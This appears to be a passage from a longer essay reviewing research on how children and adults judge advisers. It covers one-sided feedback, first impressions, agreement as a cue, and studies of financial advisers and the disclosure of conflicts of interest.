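Very young children find it hard to distrust an informant even after a plain warning. *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) describes an experiment in which a puppet looked under two cups, one of which hid a sweet, and then pointed to one cup. Four-year-olds always looked where the puppet pointed until the experimenter told them that it was a big liar who always told lies. After the warning, they chose the other cup about 77% of the time, while three-year-olds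 went on trusting the puppet.

Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, explain the difference by what children expect of people. In their model, a child judges an informant's knowledge and helpfulness together while also learning about the world. The model fitted four-year-olds best with a starting expectation of 60% that an informant would be helpful. For three-year-olds the figure was 90%, and they held the expectation more firmly, as if it rested on three past observations instead of one. After one clearly unhelpful act, the four-year-old's expectation would drop to 30%, but the three-year-old's only to 68%.

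Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that three-year-olds might simply not understand the word "liar". But *Gullible's travel* (Mascaro and Morin, 2014) describes another experiment in which children had plenty of experience to go on. A sticker was hidden in one of two bowls. An adult pointed to a bowl, and the children knew that she would keep the sticker if they failed to find it. She pointed to the empty bowl every time, and the children then saw where the sticker had been. After ten rounds, the youngest had still not learned to choose the other bowl.

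This is a problem for Shafto and colleagues' explanation too. By the same arithmetic, ten unhelpful acts in a row should lower a three-year-old's expectation of help from 90% to 21%. A strong expectation of help is therefore probably not the full explanation, unless young children fail to treat a wrong answer as evidence about the person who gave it. Mascaro and Morin think children this young hardly consider deception. Three-year-olds playing hide-and-seek, for example, often tell the seeker where they are going to hide.

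Three-year-olds do doubt some of what they are told, though. Mascaro and Sperber found that three-year-olds prefer to believe a kind informant over a mean one, and in other studies children of this age rejected statements that contradicted what they could see. They have trouble when there is only one informant and they have to infer the opposite of what that informant says.

### Losing a reputation

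Adults quickly form and revise their views of an adviser when they can see how the advice turns out. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured how much weight people gave to advice and, in one study, how much they would pay for it. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions, and an adviser's good reputation seemed easier to lose than to gain.

Weight here means how far someone moves from their first estimate towards the adviser's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If a person guesses 100, the adviser says 200 and the person settles on 130, the weight is 0.3. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, a later paper that reviews this research, reports that Yaniv and Kleinberger found average weights of 0.26 for a poor adviser and 0.52 for a good one.

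People can continue to trust an adviser less even after its advice improves. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes an experiment in which people gave a machine's recommendations less weight when the recommendations became less accurate. When the accuracy recovered, people gave them more weight again, but not as much as before. Part of this gap may have arisen because the participants' own first estimates had improved by then, so they needed less help.

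It is often reasonable to punish an adviser's errors more than you reward successes. Suppose good advisers are right 90% of the time, bad ones are right half the time, and a client starts at even odds. One correct answer raises the probability that her adviser is good to 64%, while one wrong answer lowers it to 17%. A wrong answer is stronger evidence in this example because good advisers give so few. After one, the adviser needs three correct answers in a row to get back above 50%.

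The asymmetry does more harm when good advisers are often wrong. In the lottery game, an honest adviser had a 67% chance of making at least one mistake in his first five recommendations, so a player who dropped him at the first mistake would probably have lost a helpful adviser early. Strangers can start at a disadvantage too. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, people gave 48% weight to advisers they thought were good and 32% to those they thought were poor. Advisers whom the researchers described neutrally got 37%, which was not reliably different from the 32% for poor ones.

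### Vigilant, or trusting by default?

Psychologists disagree about how well people protect themselves from bad informants. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic vigilance* that humans have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation and keep communication worthwhile despite the risk of deception. Their co-author Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argues in an interview, *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, that if listening did people more harm than good, they would have evolved to stop listening. He notes that chimpanzees usually ignore a human who points to help them find something. People can safely accept far more information than chimpanzees do, he argues, because they check what others tell them and whom they can trust.

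The communication researcher Timothy Levine holds instead that people assume others are honest unless something prompts suspicion. In *The evolution of testimony*, a reply to Sperber and colleagues, Michaelian makes the related argument that communication is reliable mainly because speakers are honest. Research on lie detection supports this. Mascaro and Morin write that American adults report telling fewer than two lies a day, that no simple behaviour reliably gives a liar away, and that people are poor at spotting lies from behaviour even when they know the liar well.

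When lies are rare, believing everyone can work better than trying to catch the liars. Imagine 100 statements, of which 95 are true, and a listener who judges both true and false statements correctly 60% of the time. She will be wrong about 40 of them if she relies on her judgement but only five if she believes everything, though those five mistakes may be the most harmful.

The best evidence for vigilance comes from experiments that tell people what the adviser stands to gain. In *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), 626 people considered recommendations from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner. In one example, the adviser recommended a credit card and would receive a referral bonus of between nothing and $1,000. People thought less of the card as the bonus grew, but the bonus mattered less when they believed the adviser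 cared about them. Their average answers closely matched those of an ideal reasoner, with correlations of 0.94 or higher.

The researchers had told these participants about the bonus, however, just as Diaconescu and colleagues had warned their players that the adviser might turn against them. Levine would expect suspicion in both cases. He and Mercier differ more over what people do without a prompt, and there the rectangle game favours Levine, because almost nobody suspected the misleading provider without a story to warn them. Mercier could fairly reply that people normally check a claim against what they already know, and that the players had no knowledge of the hidden rectangles to check against. Even three-year-olds check claims this way. But people who need advice often know too little about the subject for such checks to help much.

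Sperber and Mercier could also point to how little weight people give to advice, since someone who moves only a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate is hard to fool completely. But this also means that people benefit less from good advice. Stronger evidence of vigilance would be people discounting bad advice much more than good. They do discount it somewhat more, but the meta-analysis found that only an adviser's perceived accuracy, not their actual accuracy, independently predicted how far people followed the advice.

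On this evidence, adults mostly start from trust and are fairly good at withdrawing it when they know about an adviser's motive or see bad results. They are much worse at noticing a hidden motive or working out the truth from clues chosen to mislead them. They therefore suspect advisers who give them some reason to. A friend who mentions his $1,000 referral bonus loses credibility he would have kept by staying quiet, while an enemy who tells the truth until the decisive day gives them no reason to suspect him.

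## Judging advisers when the results stay hidden

The players in the lottery game saw the result of every bet, but a patient who refuses an operation never finds out how it would have gone. A man who pays a lawyer to draft his will may die before anyone finds out whether it works.

Not seeing how advice turned out distorts people's trust in advisers. People who see only the results of advice they followed can go on distrusting advisers who deserve more trust. If they see no results at all, they have to judge an adviser by something else, such as how often the adviser agrees with them.

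### One-sided feedback

In *Why So Cynical?* (2010), the psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning studied the first problem with a money game. A player received €7.50 and could keep it or hand it to a stranger. Handing it over turned it into €30, and the stranger then either gave half back or kept everything. A player who handed over the money would therefore gain or lose €7.50, so doing so paid on average if more than 50% of strangers shared.

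According to Jeremy Dean's summary, *The Trust Gap*, 120 people watched short videos of 56 strangers. They expected 52% of the strangers to share, but 80% did. A player who trusted everyone would have averaged €12 a round. People remained pessimistic even when they were paid for accurate estimates.

In *Trust as a personal resource*, Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues describe three versions of the experiment. One group never learned what any stranger had done. Another learned only about the strangers they had trusted, as people usually do in life. The third learned about every stranger, and only this group became clearly less pessimistic. Its members raised their estimate to 71% and handed over the money 70% of the time. Fetchenhauer and colleagues write that the bias vanished in this group, though by Dean's figures it shrank from 28 percentage points to 9.

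The group with one-sided feedback learned surprisingly little. A player who trusted 28 of the 56 strangers, choosing no better than chance, would have seen about 22 of them share, which should have been encouraging. Perhaps players credited their own judgement and assumed that the strangers they turned down would have kept the money. On that assumption, only 22 of the 56 strangers, or 39%, were trustworthy.

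This pessimism is common. Fetchenhauer and colleagues report that across many such games, about 75% of people prove trustworthy, and players underestimate the figure by 20 to 30%. But an adviser has to know the subject, not just be decent like a stranger splitting €30, so the 80% can't be used to estimate how many financial advisers are sound. The difficulty of learning from one-sided feedback probably does carry over to advice, though.

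People also trust more often than their own predictions justify. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, describe two earlier studies in which players put the chance of getting their money back at 45% and 59%. The same players wanted at least a 62% or 75% chance of winning before they would bet the money on a lottery. Their answers implied that only 30% of them should trust the stranger, but 64% and 56% did. Dunning and colleagues think people feel they ought not to question a stranger's character. This politeness leads to some good experiences that people would have missed if they had acted on their pessimism. It probably helps less when a client is scrolling through a list of advisers, because passing over a name doesn't insult anyone.

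In the town of 100 advisers, a client who avoids all 35 with the warning sign follows 60 sound advisers and 5 unsound ones. She discovers the five, perhaps by being harmed, but never learns about the 20 sound advisers she turned away. She therefore thinks she has made five mistakes when she has made 25. Her experience would have been the same if all 35 had been sound, so she cannot learn from it whether the warning sign is useful.

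She may also become stricter. Suppose that after her five bad experiences she adopts another warning sign, which 3 of those 5 unsound advisers and 15 of the 60 sound ones show. Her visible mistakes fall from five to two, but she now turns away 35 sound advisers instead of 20. For household repairs, where good advice saves $100 and bad advice wastes $50, the new rule saves her $150 and costs her $1,500, but she notices only the $150. For the savings decision, which required 89% confidence, she would be right to turn away the extra 18 advisers because only 83% of them are sound, but she would need to know about the 15 sound ones to work that out.

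Some advice can be checked whether or not anyone follows it. A client who ignores a stock tip can still look up the price a year later. One-sided feedback is a problem mainly for advice that can be tested only by following it, such as a recommended repair or course of treatment.

### Bad first impressions

The players in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's game met each stranger once. Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, considered people who can choose whether to meet again, and who usually go back to those they like. Later meetings tend to correct a first impression that was too good, but one that was too bad may prevent later meetings and so go uncorrected. Denrell and others call this the hot stove effect.

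This can happen even when contact does not end completely. An example in Denrell's later paper, *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024), can be restated in terms of advice. A client consults a new adviser twice and scores each piece of advice by how much better or worse than average it turned out. The adviser is exactly average, so his scores vary around zero. She consults him ten more times if the first two scores average above zero, but only once more if they average below zero.

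If the first two scores average +1, the next ten should average about zero, leaving the client's overall average near 2/12, or 0.17. If the first two average −1, the one further score should also be about zero, leaving her overall average near −2/3, or −0.67. Later scores therefore dilute the adviser's good luck much more than his bad luck. With typical variation of one point in the scores, 59% of such clients will rate this exactly average adviser below average.

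The bias comes from letting early results decide how many later ones the client sees, not from an error in her averaging. It would disappear if she fixed the number of consultations in advance, and reverse if she gathered more evidence after a bad start than after a good one. A regulator that investigates only advisers with early complaints might therefore think too well of advisers overall.

A more careful client would allow for how little she had seen. Denrell proves that such clients' ratings are right on average, across many clients and advisers, but under standard assumptions most of the ratings still fall below the quality of a typical adviser. This is because clients who start with a low opinion gather little evidence that could raise it, while those who start with a high opinion gather more, which leads some of them to lower it.

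*Why Most People Disapprove of Me* adds that bad impressions are more likely to change when people meet often regardless of what they think of each other. Denrell suggests this could help explain why people think worse of members of other groups, whom they meet less. A patient in a village with one doctor may eventually discover that he is better than he first seemed, while a patient in a city can leave before finding out. She may lose little if the next doctor is just as good, but a client who dismisses every adviser of a certain kind can lose a great deal.

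When contact does continue, people can revise a bad impression. *How Adolescents and Adults Learn About Changes in the Trustworthiness of Others* describes a game with one partner who returned a lot of money at first and another who returned little. Later both returned a medium amount. Players began to give more to the partner who had improved, but did not give less to the one who had got worse.

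Yaniv and Kleinberger found the opposite pattern with advice, where good reputations fell further than bad ones rose. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* suggests a reason. People notice a single bad miss from an adviser they expect to be accurate, but an accurate estimate from one they expect to be erratic doesn't surprise them, because even an erratic adviser is sometimes right. A client with a bad impression of an adviser may therefore have to keep consulting them for some time before it improves much.

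Distrust can also cause the treatment that seems to justify it. Fetchenhauer and colleagues cite a study that followed nearly 20,000 Americans for four years and found that cynicism led to more disrespectful treatment, which in turn led to more cynicism. These people had plenty of experience to learn from, but their own distrust had partly shaped it.

### Judging by agreement

Following advice does not always reveal whether it was right. To study how people judge advisers when they can't find out, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) ran an experiment, reported in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*. Participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second. They said which box held more dots and how sure they were, heard a virtual adviser's opinion, and then answered again. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone's first answer was right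 about 70% of the time. About half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the rest never learned which answers were wrong.

One of their experiments had three advisers, who differed in when they agreed with the participant.

| Participant's first answer | Bias-sharing adviser agrees | Unbiased adviser agrees | Anti-bias adviser agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and sure | 80% | 70% | 60% |
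| Right, and fairly sure | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Right, but unsure | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong | 30% | 30% | 30% |

All three advisers were right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant 58% of the time. Participants who heard the tone trusted the anti-bias adviser most and the bias-sharing adviser least. This was sensible even though the advisers were equally accurate, because the anti-bias adviser gave the most support to the people who most needed it, those who were right but unsure.

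Without the tone, participants trusted the bias-sharing adviser most, and her advice changed their answers most. The reversal was only partial, because she was reliably ahead of the unbiased adviser, but her lead over the anti-bias adviser was small enough to be due to chance. The analysis covered only 48 people.

Judging by agreement is not foolish in itself. Suppose a client is right with probability a on questions that have two possible answers, an adviser is right with probability b, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree with probability

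ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

because they agree when both are right and when both are wrong. How much this reveals depends on the client.

| How often the client is right | Agreement with an adviser who is right 60% of the time | Agreement with an adviser who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% | 74% |
| 70% | 54% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 48% | 44% |

A client who knows the subject well can pick out the better adviser fairly easily. A client who is guessing learns nothing from whether an adviser agrees with them, and one who is wrong more often than right will tend to prefer the worse adviser. Unfortunately, people who need advice are more likely to be guessing or usually wrong.

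A client can do better by taking her own confidence into account. If she is 80% sure of an answer and the adviser disagrees, he has a 20% chance of being right. If she was only guessing, she learns almost nothing about him from the disagreement. She can even discover that an adviser is better than she is, because a good adviser will agree most consistently with the answers she is surest of. In another of Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments, where advisers' mistakes were independent of the participants', people without the tone were still influenced more by advisers who were right 80% of the time than by those who were right 60%.

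Agreement is a poor guide when client and adviser share a bias. If both get their opinions from the same newsletter, which is right 60% of the time, they will always agree, and the client will think highly of the adviser. An independent adviser who is right 80% of the time will agree with her only 56% of the time and seem much worse to her. Goldman warned novices not to count an expert's disciples as separate witnesses, and the client's own agreement isn't separate evidence here, because she follows the same newsletter as the adviser.

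Pescetelli and Yeung tested this by separating agreement from accuracy. Without the tone, people's trust ratings followed how often an adviser agreed with them, and accuracy made no clear difference. But people gave slightly more weight to accurate advisers when revising their answers, so they had picked up some of the difference in accuracy without reporting it in their ratings. With the tone, accuracy mattered most, though people still preferred advisers who agreed with them.

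One adviser in that experiment agreed with participants 79% of the time when they were right and 83% of the time when they were wrong. If a participant was right 70% of the time, this adviser's agreement should have lowered their confidence from 70% to 69%. Agreement from an accurate adviser who often disagreed should have raised it to 92%.

### Confidence and shown trust

People also take an adviser's confidence as a sign of accuracy. Haran and Weisel (2025), in *Trust is a two-way street*, note that people do this even though confidence and accuracy are weakly related at best, and even when advisers exaggerate their confidence to persuade. Pescetelli and Yeung describe earlier research by Sah, Moore and MacCoun, in which confident advisers who were wrong lost their reputations when results were easy to get. When there were no results, confident advisers were more influential whether or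 not they were accurate.

An adviser's confidence is useful if it varies with accuracy. In the experiment with independent advisers, every adviser said "I'm sure" half the time and "I think" the other half. Some were always right when they said "I'm sure", while others were no more accurate than when they said "I think". Participants gave more weight to the advisers whose confidence varied with their accuracy, even without the feedback tone.

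By the researchers' measure, the most informative of these advisers was right only 60% of the time. She was always right when she was sure and wrong 80% of the time when she wasn't. A listener who followed her when she was sure and did the opposite when she was unsure would have been right 90% of the time. But the listener would first have to discover this pattern, which is much easier when they can check the results.

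An adviser's trust in other people seems to have even less to do with accuracy, but Haran and Weisel found that it makes advice more persuasive. In their experiments, the adviser started with ten points and passed either all ten or only one to a partner. The points tripled on the way, and the partner could later send some back. Before deciding whether to return any, the partner answered a series of questions with the adviser's help. Partners gave more weight to the advice if the adviser had trusted them with all ten points.

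The project comprised five studies with 1,599 participants. People usually make too little use of good advice. A show of trust by the adviser partly corrected this, but it also made people rely too much on bad advice. The effect appeared even when the adviser had trusted somebody else, so people were not only returning a favour. Haran and Weisel found evidence that people think trusting advisers are more competent and that they want to repay trust. Because the studies compared trusting advisers with distrusting ones, part of the difference may come from people resenting distrust.

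Haran and Weisel point out that advisers can use displays of trust strategically. For example, a car dealer may sell more cars by letting customers take one home overnight. The loan shows that he expects the customer to return the car, but it isn't evidence that the gearbox is sound.

### Getting better evidence

The best-tested remedy for one-sided feedback is to show people what happened with those they rejected, which raised the estimate in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's game from 52% to 71%. A client can sometimes do this herself by recording advice she turned down and checking it later. Where the results depend on someone following the advice, she needs to hear from clients who did. Online reviews help only partly. Denrell (2024) notes that consumers avoid products with poor reviews, so few people are left to correct a review that was too harsh. The same could happen to an adviser whose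 first two clients were unlucky.

Small trials can help, but only if they include advisers the client would otherwise reject. Every round of the money game was in effect a small trial, and players who learned only about the strangers they had chosen to trust stayed pessimistic. Suppose the client in the town asks 7 of the 35 advisers with the warning sign for advice on household repairs. On average, four will prove sound, and she will make a net gain of $250 and learn that the sign is weaker than she thought. As with starting small, she needs a task that an unsound adviser might fail.

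The evidence for trials comes mostly from repeated games in which partners choose whether to return money. In *Ethnic discrimination unlearned*, participants played for a few euros a round with White and Arab partners. Some partners in each group returned money 75% of the time and others 25% of the time, and experience with them reduced the participants' ethnic bias. *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* (Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues, 2025) analysed 68 studies with more than 8,000 participants, and its findings suggest that partners' actual behaviour influences what people learn. None of these studies tested whether clients would do better by deliberately trying advisers they distrust.

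Another approach, based on Denrell's arithmetic, is to decide in advance how many times to consult each adviser. That removes the bias from a simple average, but Denrell also points out that it makes little sense to keep sampling an option that is clearly worse than the others. This approach suits decisions where a few more bad recommendations would do little harm.

Records of past results are the most direct remedy for judging advisers by whether they agree with us. The tone in Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments provided such a record and made accuracy count for much more, though people still favoured advisers who agreed with them. Even an incomplete record may help. In the researchers' computer simulations, groups with opposite biases came to trust their own members more when results were missing, and this preference weakened as results became more frequent.

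Their experiments suggest how to choose a second opinion, though they did not test second opinions as a remedy. A client who cannot see results will tend to favor someone who shares her firmest beliefs, and that person is likely to repeat her mistakes. She would do better to ask someone with different training or sources, even if she finds that person less convincing.

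## Financial advisers: sincere mistakes, commissions and disclosure

Many investors choose an adviser for reasons that have little to do with returns, even though they can see their returns. Financial advice is one of the few fields where researchers can compare what advisers recommend with what they buy for themselves, which helps researchers estimate how much bad advice is dishonest.

### Why people pay for advice that loses to the market

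An index fund holds a whole market cheaply, while an actively managed fund pays someone to pick investments. In *Money Doctors*, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015) cite estimates that the average mutual fund trails passive investing by about two-thirds of a percentage point a year. Investors who also pay a broker or adviser may trail it by 2 points. They argue that people keep paying because many are too nervous to take financial risks alone. These investors choose a manager much as they would a doctor, hiring someone they trust even if his advice is generic and expensive.

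Trust in this model is narrower than Baier's. It makes the same investment feel less risky, and it comes from personal relationships, familiarity and advertising, not from past performance. A client can keep her savings in the bank or put a share x of them into riskier assets through a manager. Her satisfaction with the investment is

x(R − f) − (a/2)x²σ

where R is the average return above the bank's, f is the manager's fee, σ is the variance of the return, and a is her anxiety about taking risks with that manager. She does best by investing a share (R − f)/(aσ), so she invests more with a manager who makes her less anxious.

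Suppose R is 6%, σ is 0.04, a is 1.5 and the manager charges 1.5%. A client with $100,000 invests $75,000 of it. On average this earns her $4,500 a year more than the bank would, and she keeps $3,375 after paying the manager $1,125. An index fund would cost her far less, but in the model she would never buy one by herself.

A rival offering the same portfolio at a lower price may not win her over. If the portfolio would feel 25% riskier in the rival's hands, he has to charge less than about 0.97% before she will move. In equilibrium both managers charge

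(R/2) × θ/(1 + θ)

where θ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much more clients trust one manager than the other. If clients trust both equally, competition drives the fee to zero, since the model leaves out managers' costs. At the other extreme, managers take a quarter of the extra return. If clients came to trust all managers more, they would invest more but pay the same percentage.

The client gains from having a manager if she would otherwise have left everything in the bank, but loses if she would have bought an index fund. Gennaioli and colleagues cite research in which people who used advisers took more market risk than similar people who did not. Weber, Germann and Loos, in *Trust and Delegated Investing*, tested the effect of trust in a laboratory, where managers first showed how trustworthy they were by returning money in a game. Investors then took substantially more risk with the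 more trustworthy managers, even when those managers charged more.

The model's results are less reassuring when clients have mistaken beliefs. Suppose an asset returns 4 percentage points more than a bank deposit, but clients who have watched it rise expect 8 points more. Managers charge a fraction of the extra return clients expect, so the fee rate doubles. Clients also invest twice as much, so fee income quadruples. A manager who knows that the asset is overpriced would lose money by saying so. He might build a reputation for skill by advising against popular investments, but he has less incentive to do so because clients who trust their own manager are slow to leave for a better one.

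### Visitors with portfolios

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained visitors with different portfolios to financial advisers to see what advisers do with clients' mistakes. Some visitors had been chasing funds with high recent returns, a habit that suits advisers who earn money from trades. Others held company stock or a diversified set of very cheap index funds, neither of which earns an adviser much. The advisers worked in the Boston area, according to Washington Monthly's *Think Twice About That Financial Advisor* (2012).

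The advisers failed to correct the visitors' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that earned them money. They encouraged visitors to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when visitors already had a cheap, diversified portfolio. This last result is the most damaging, because those visitors would have done better to ignore the advice. Washington Monthly points out that the right advice may be simple and free, which makes things difficult for advisers. Schoar has worried that honest advisers struggle to compete with those who make exaggerated claims to badly informed clients.

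The visits showed what advisers recommended but not what they believed. An adviser who knows index funds are better but wants the commission would give this advice, and so would one who is convinced good managers beat the market.

### Advisers with a record

Some advisers are dishonest. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) studied about 1.2 million American advisers between 2005 and 2015. They found that 7% had a record of misconduct, and that roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. They counted regulatory offences, criminal offences and customer disputes that ended in the customer's favour as misconduct. The median settlement was $40,000.

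Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to engage in new misconduct. Since they make up 7% of advisers, they should account for about 35% of it. A client who avoids everyone with a record still has 93 of every 100 advisers to choose from, and so gives up much less than a client who acts on the warning sign in the town of 100 advisers. But about two-thirds of new misconduct comes from advisers whose records had been clean.

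About half of advisers who commit misconduct lose their jobs, but Egan and colleagues found that 44% of those find another in the industry within a year, often at firms that employ more offenders. At some large firms, more than one adviser in seven had a record of misconduct, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. The records are public, but many clients may not know they exist. Misconduct was more common in counties with older, richer or less educated populations, which suggests that some firms specialise in clients who don't check advisers' records.

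An adviser gets a misconduct record only if someone complains or investigates. A client whose adviser sincerely recommends an expensive fund may never do either, particularly if a rising market increases her balance every year.

### Advisers who take their own advice

The best evidence on what advisers believe comes from Canada. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, found that advisers generally invested their own money the way they advised their clients to, with similarly poor results. The data came from two firms and covered 3,276 advisers' personal portfolios and nearly 500,000 clients from 1999 to 2013. The advisers could recommend almost any mutual fund and earned commissions on what they sold.

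| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of money in passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Average yearly expenses of funds | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Average past-year ranking of the funds they bought (100 is best) | 60 | 63 |
| Yearly trading as a share of a general account | 34% | 52% |
| Yearly return against passive benchmarks, after fees and commissions | −3.2% | −3.0% |

The last row allows for the commissions that advisers earned on their own purchases. If a passive portfolio returned 6% a year, $100,000 would grow to about $321,000 in 20 years. With a shortfall of 3 points a year, it would grow to about $181,000. The shortfall is larger than *Money Doctors* would suggest, since the highest fee in that model is 1.5% when the extra return is 6%.

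Advisers evidently influenced what their clients bought, rather than just attracting clients who already shared their tastes. Linnainmaa and colleagues studied clients who had to change advisers because the old one died, retired or left the industry. Before the change, more than 5% of a client's purchases coincided with purchases by the current adviser and about 1% with purchases by the future one. Afterwards, the overlap with the new adviser rose more than fourfold.

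Linnainmaa and colleagues found evidence that advisers bought bad funds for themselves because they believed in them, not to make their sales pitch more convincing. More than 400 advisers stopped advising during the study period, and most kept their portfolios at the same firm. They went on chasing returns and buying expensive, actively managed funds when they no longer had clients to persuade. Advisers who had first been clients had invested in much the same way before they became advisers. Advisers with large personal portfolios, who would lose the most money by pretending, invested more like their clients than other advisers did.

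The funds that advisers bought only for themselves had even higher fees and more avoidable risk than the funds only their clients bought. Advisers would have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients' portfolios. Advisers who were knowingly selling bad products would not have bought worse ones for themselves.

Like Irving, these advisers are sincere but wrong, so a client looking for bad intent would miss them. Asking whether they earn commissions does not help, because they all do. Asking whether they own the fund themselves does not help either, because they can truthfully say yes. They would also pass Plutarch's test of constancy, since they behave the same way with clients and without them.

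Suppose that of 100 advisers, 30 are sound, 60 are sincerely mistaken and 10 dishonestly recommend funds they would never buy themselves. A client who rejected all 10 dishonest advisers would raise her chance of getting a sound one only from 30% to 33%. She would do better to compare the recommended fund's fees, which are printed in its documents, with those of an index fund. She can do this without judging the adviser's character.

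Few clients seem to choose this way. Clients whose advisers had the worst-performing personal portfolios earned about 1.6 percentage points a year less than clients whose advisers had the best-performing ones. Yet advisers who bought expensive funds had, if anything, more clients than others. An investor sees her own return but not what a cheaper portfolio of similar risk would have earned, so her feedback is one-sided, somewhat like that in the money game.

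The Canadian evidence does not show that the industry is free of conflicts of interest. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an early draft of the same research, reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves. The data also come from two firms in one country. And commissions can lead to advice that suits the sellers even when every adviser is sincere, for example if firms hire people who already believe in expensive funds. Linnainmaa and colleagues doubt that the two firms did this, because their advisers worked more like franchisees than employees. But an adviser who believed in index funds would still have found it hard to earn a living from commissions.

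### Telling the client about the commission

*Money Doctors* discloses on its first page that Shleifer and Vishny co-founded a money management firm and that Vishny still owned part of it. A reader may reasonably wonder how far to discount the paper's conclusion that managers leave clients better off. She can check the algebra, but she cannot tell from the disclosure whether this financial interest affected the choice of assumptions, or by how much.

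Clients have the same problem when an adviser discloses a commission. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that disclosure could make advice worse without making listeners cautious enough to compensate. Cain's dissertation describes the experiment in detail. The participants were 147 students, who played either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and suggested a value for each. Estimators read a suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned money for guessing accurately. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. In one group with this conflict of interest, estimators saw it disclosed in large type under the adviser's suggestion.

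The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00, but estimators discounted them by only about $2.70 more. Their guesses therefore rose too, but the rise was small enough to be chance. Their errors also increased, by more than chance would plausibly explain. With disclosure, guesses averaged almost exactly the right value but varied widely, perhaps because estimators could not tell how much to discount.

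Cain acknowledges that people tended to undervalue the jars, so an adviser who exaggerated a little could accidentally bring an estimator closer to the truth. This is why an undisclosed conflict appears to have done no harm. When Cain measured errors against the private estimates of advisers without a conflict, the estimators' average error rose from $3.41 with no conflict to $4.52 with a hidden conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one.

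Cain and his co-authors offer two reasons why advisers exaggerated more after disclosure. An adviser who expects the listener to discount his advice may inflate it to compensate. He may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect they call moral licensing. Listeners, meanwhile, find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In another experiment Cain reports, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Warning them that someone had chosen the figure to push their answers up or down did not significantly change its influence.

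### Following advice one no longer trusts

Even a client who fully understands a warning may not act on it. In Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), people in Pittsburgh chose between two lotteries after hearing a stranger's advice. They could see all the prizes, and one lottery was plainly better; 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it. But many of the advisers would get a prize only if the chooser picked the worse lottery.

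When these advisers kept quiet about their interest, 42% of choosers picked the worse lottery, compared with 76% when the advisers disclosed it. With more valuable prizes, the figures were 30% and 75%. Choosers who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less, but they also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more uncomfortable refusing, as if they had been asked for a favour.

Sah and colleagues then varied who told the chooser about the conflict.

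| How the chooser learned of the conflict | Picked the worse lottery |
|---|---|
| The adviser disclosed it in person | 77% |
| Someone else disclosed it, and the adviser knew | 60% |
| Someone else disclosed it, and the adviser did not know | 43% |

Privacy also helped. In another experiment, 71% of choosers picked the worse lottery in front of an adviser who had disclosed a conflict of interest. The figure fell to 41% when they could change their minds after he left. Among choosers who decided privately from the start, disclosure still raised the figure from 12% to 42%, so privacy did not remove the pressure completely.

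Refusing advice can also feel like making an accusation. In a related experiment that the Los Angeles Times described, 8% of passengers taking a survey chose a lottery when a man gave no advice, 20% when he recommended it, and 42% when he added that he would get a bonus. Those told about the bonus said they trusted him less but did not want to imply that it had biased him. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) found the same worry in medical scenarios. This worry resembles the politeness that led players in the money game to trust strangers they expected to cheat them.

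These results concern small prizes and brief meetings with strangers. With a pension at stake, a client has a much stronger reason to refuse, but she may also have known her adviser for years, which makes refusing him more awkward. Reading the disclosure at home and deciding there would be sensible.

### When disclosure helps

Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) had advisers help people estimate how many dots in a large grid were filled in. The advisers knew the answer, but the people they advised saw only a small corner of the grid. In the first experiment, every adviser earned more if the estimate was too high, and disclosing this made the advice less accurate, as it had with the coins. Advice was too high by 29 dots on average without disclosure and by 92 with it.

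In the second experiment, advisers could choose to be paid for accuracy instead. Without disclosure, 63% accepted the conflict of interest, but only 33% did when they would have to disclose it. With disclosure, advice was on average 8 dots too high, compared with 62 without it, and the share of people who estimated correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Advisers who turned down the conflict earned less on average than those who accepted it, and most gave ethical reasons for their choice. In a third experiment, letting advisers decide whether to disclose worked nearly as well as requiring them to, provided the other person learned when an adviser had chosen not to.

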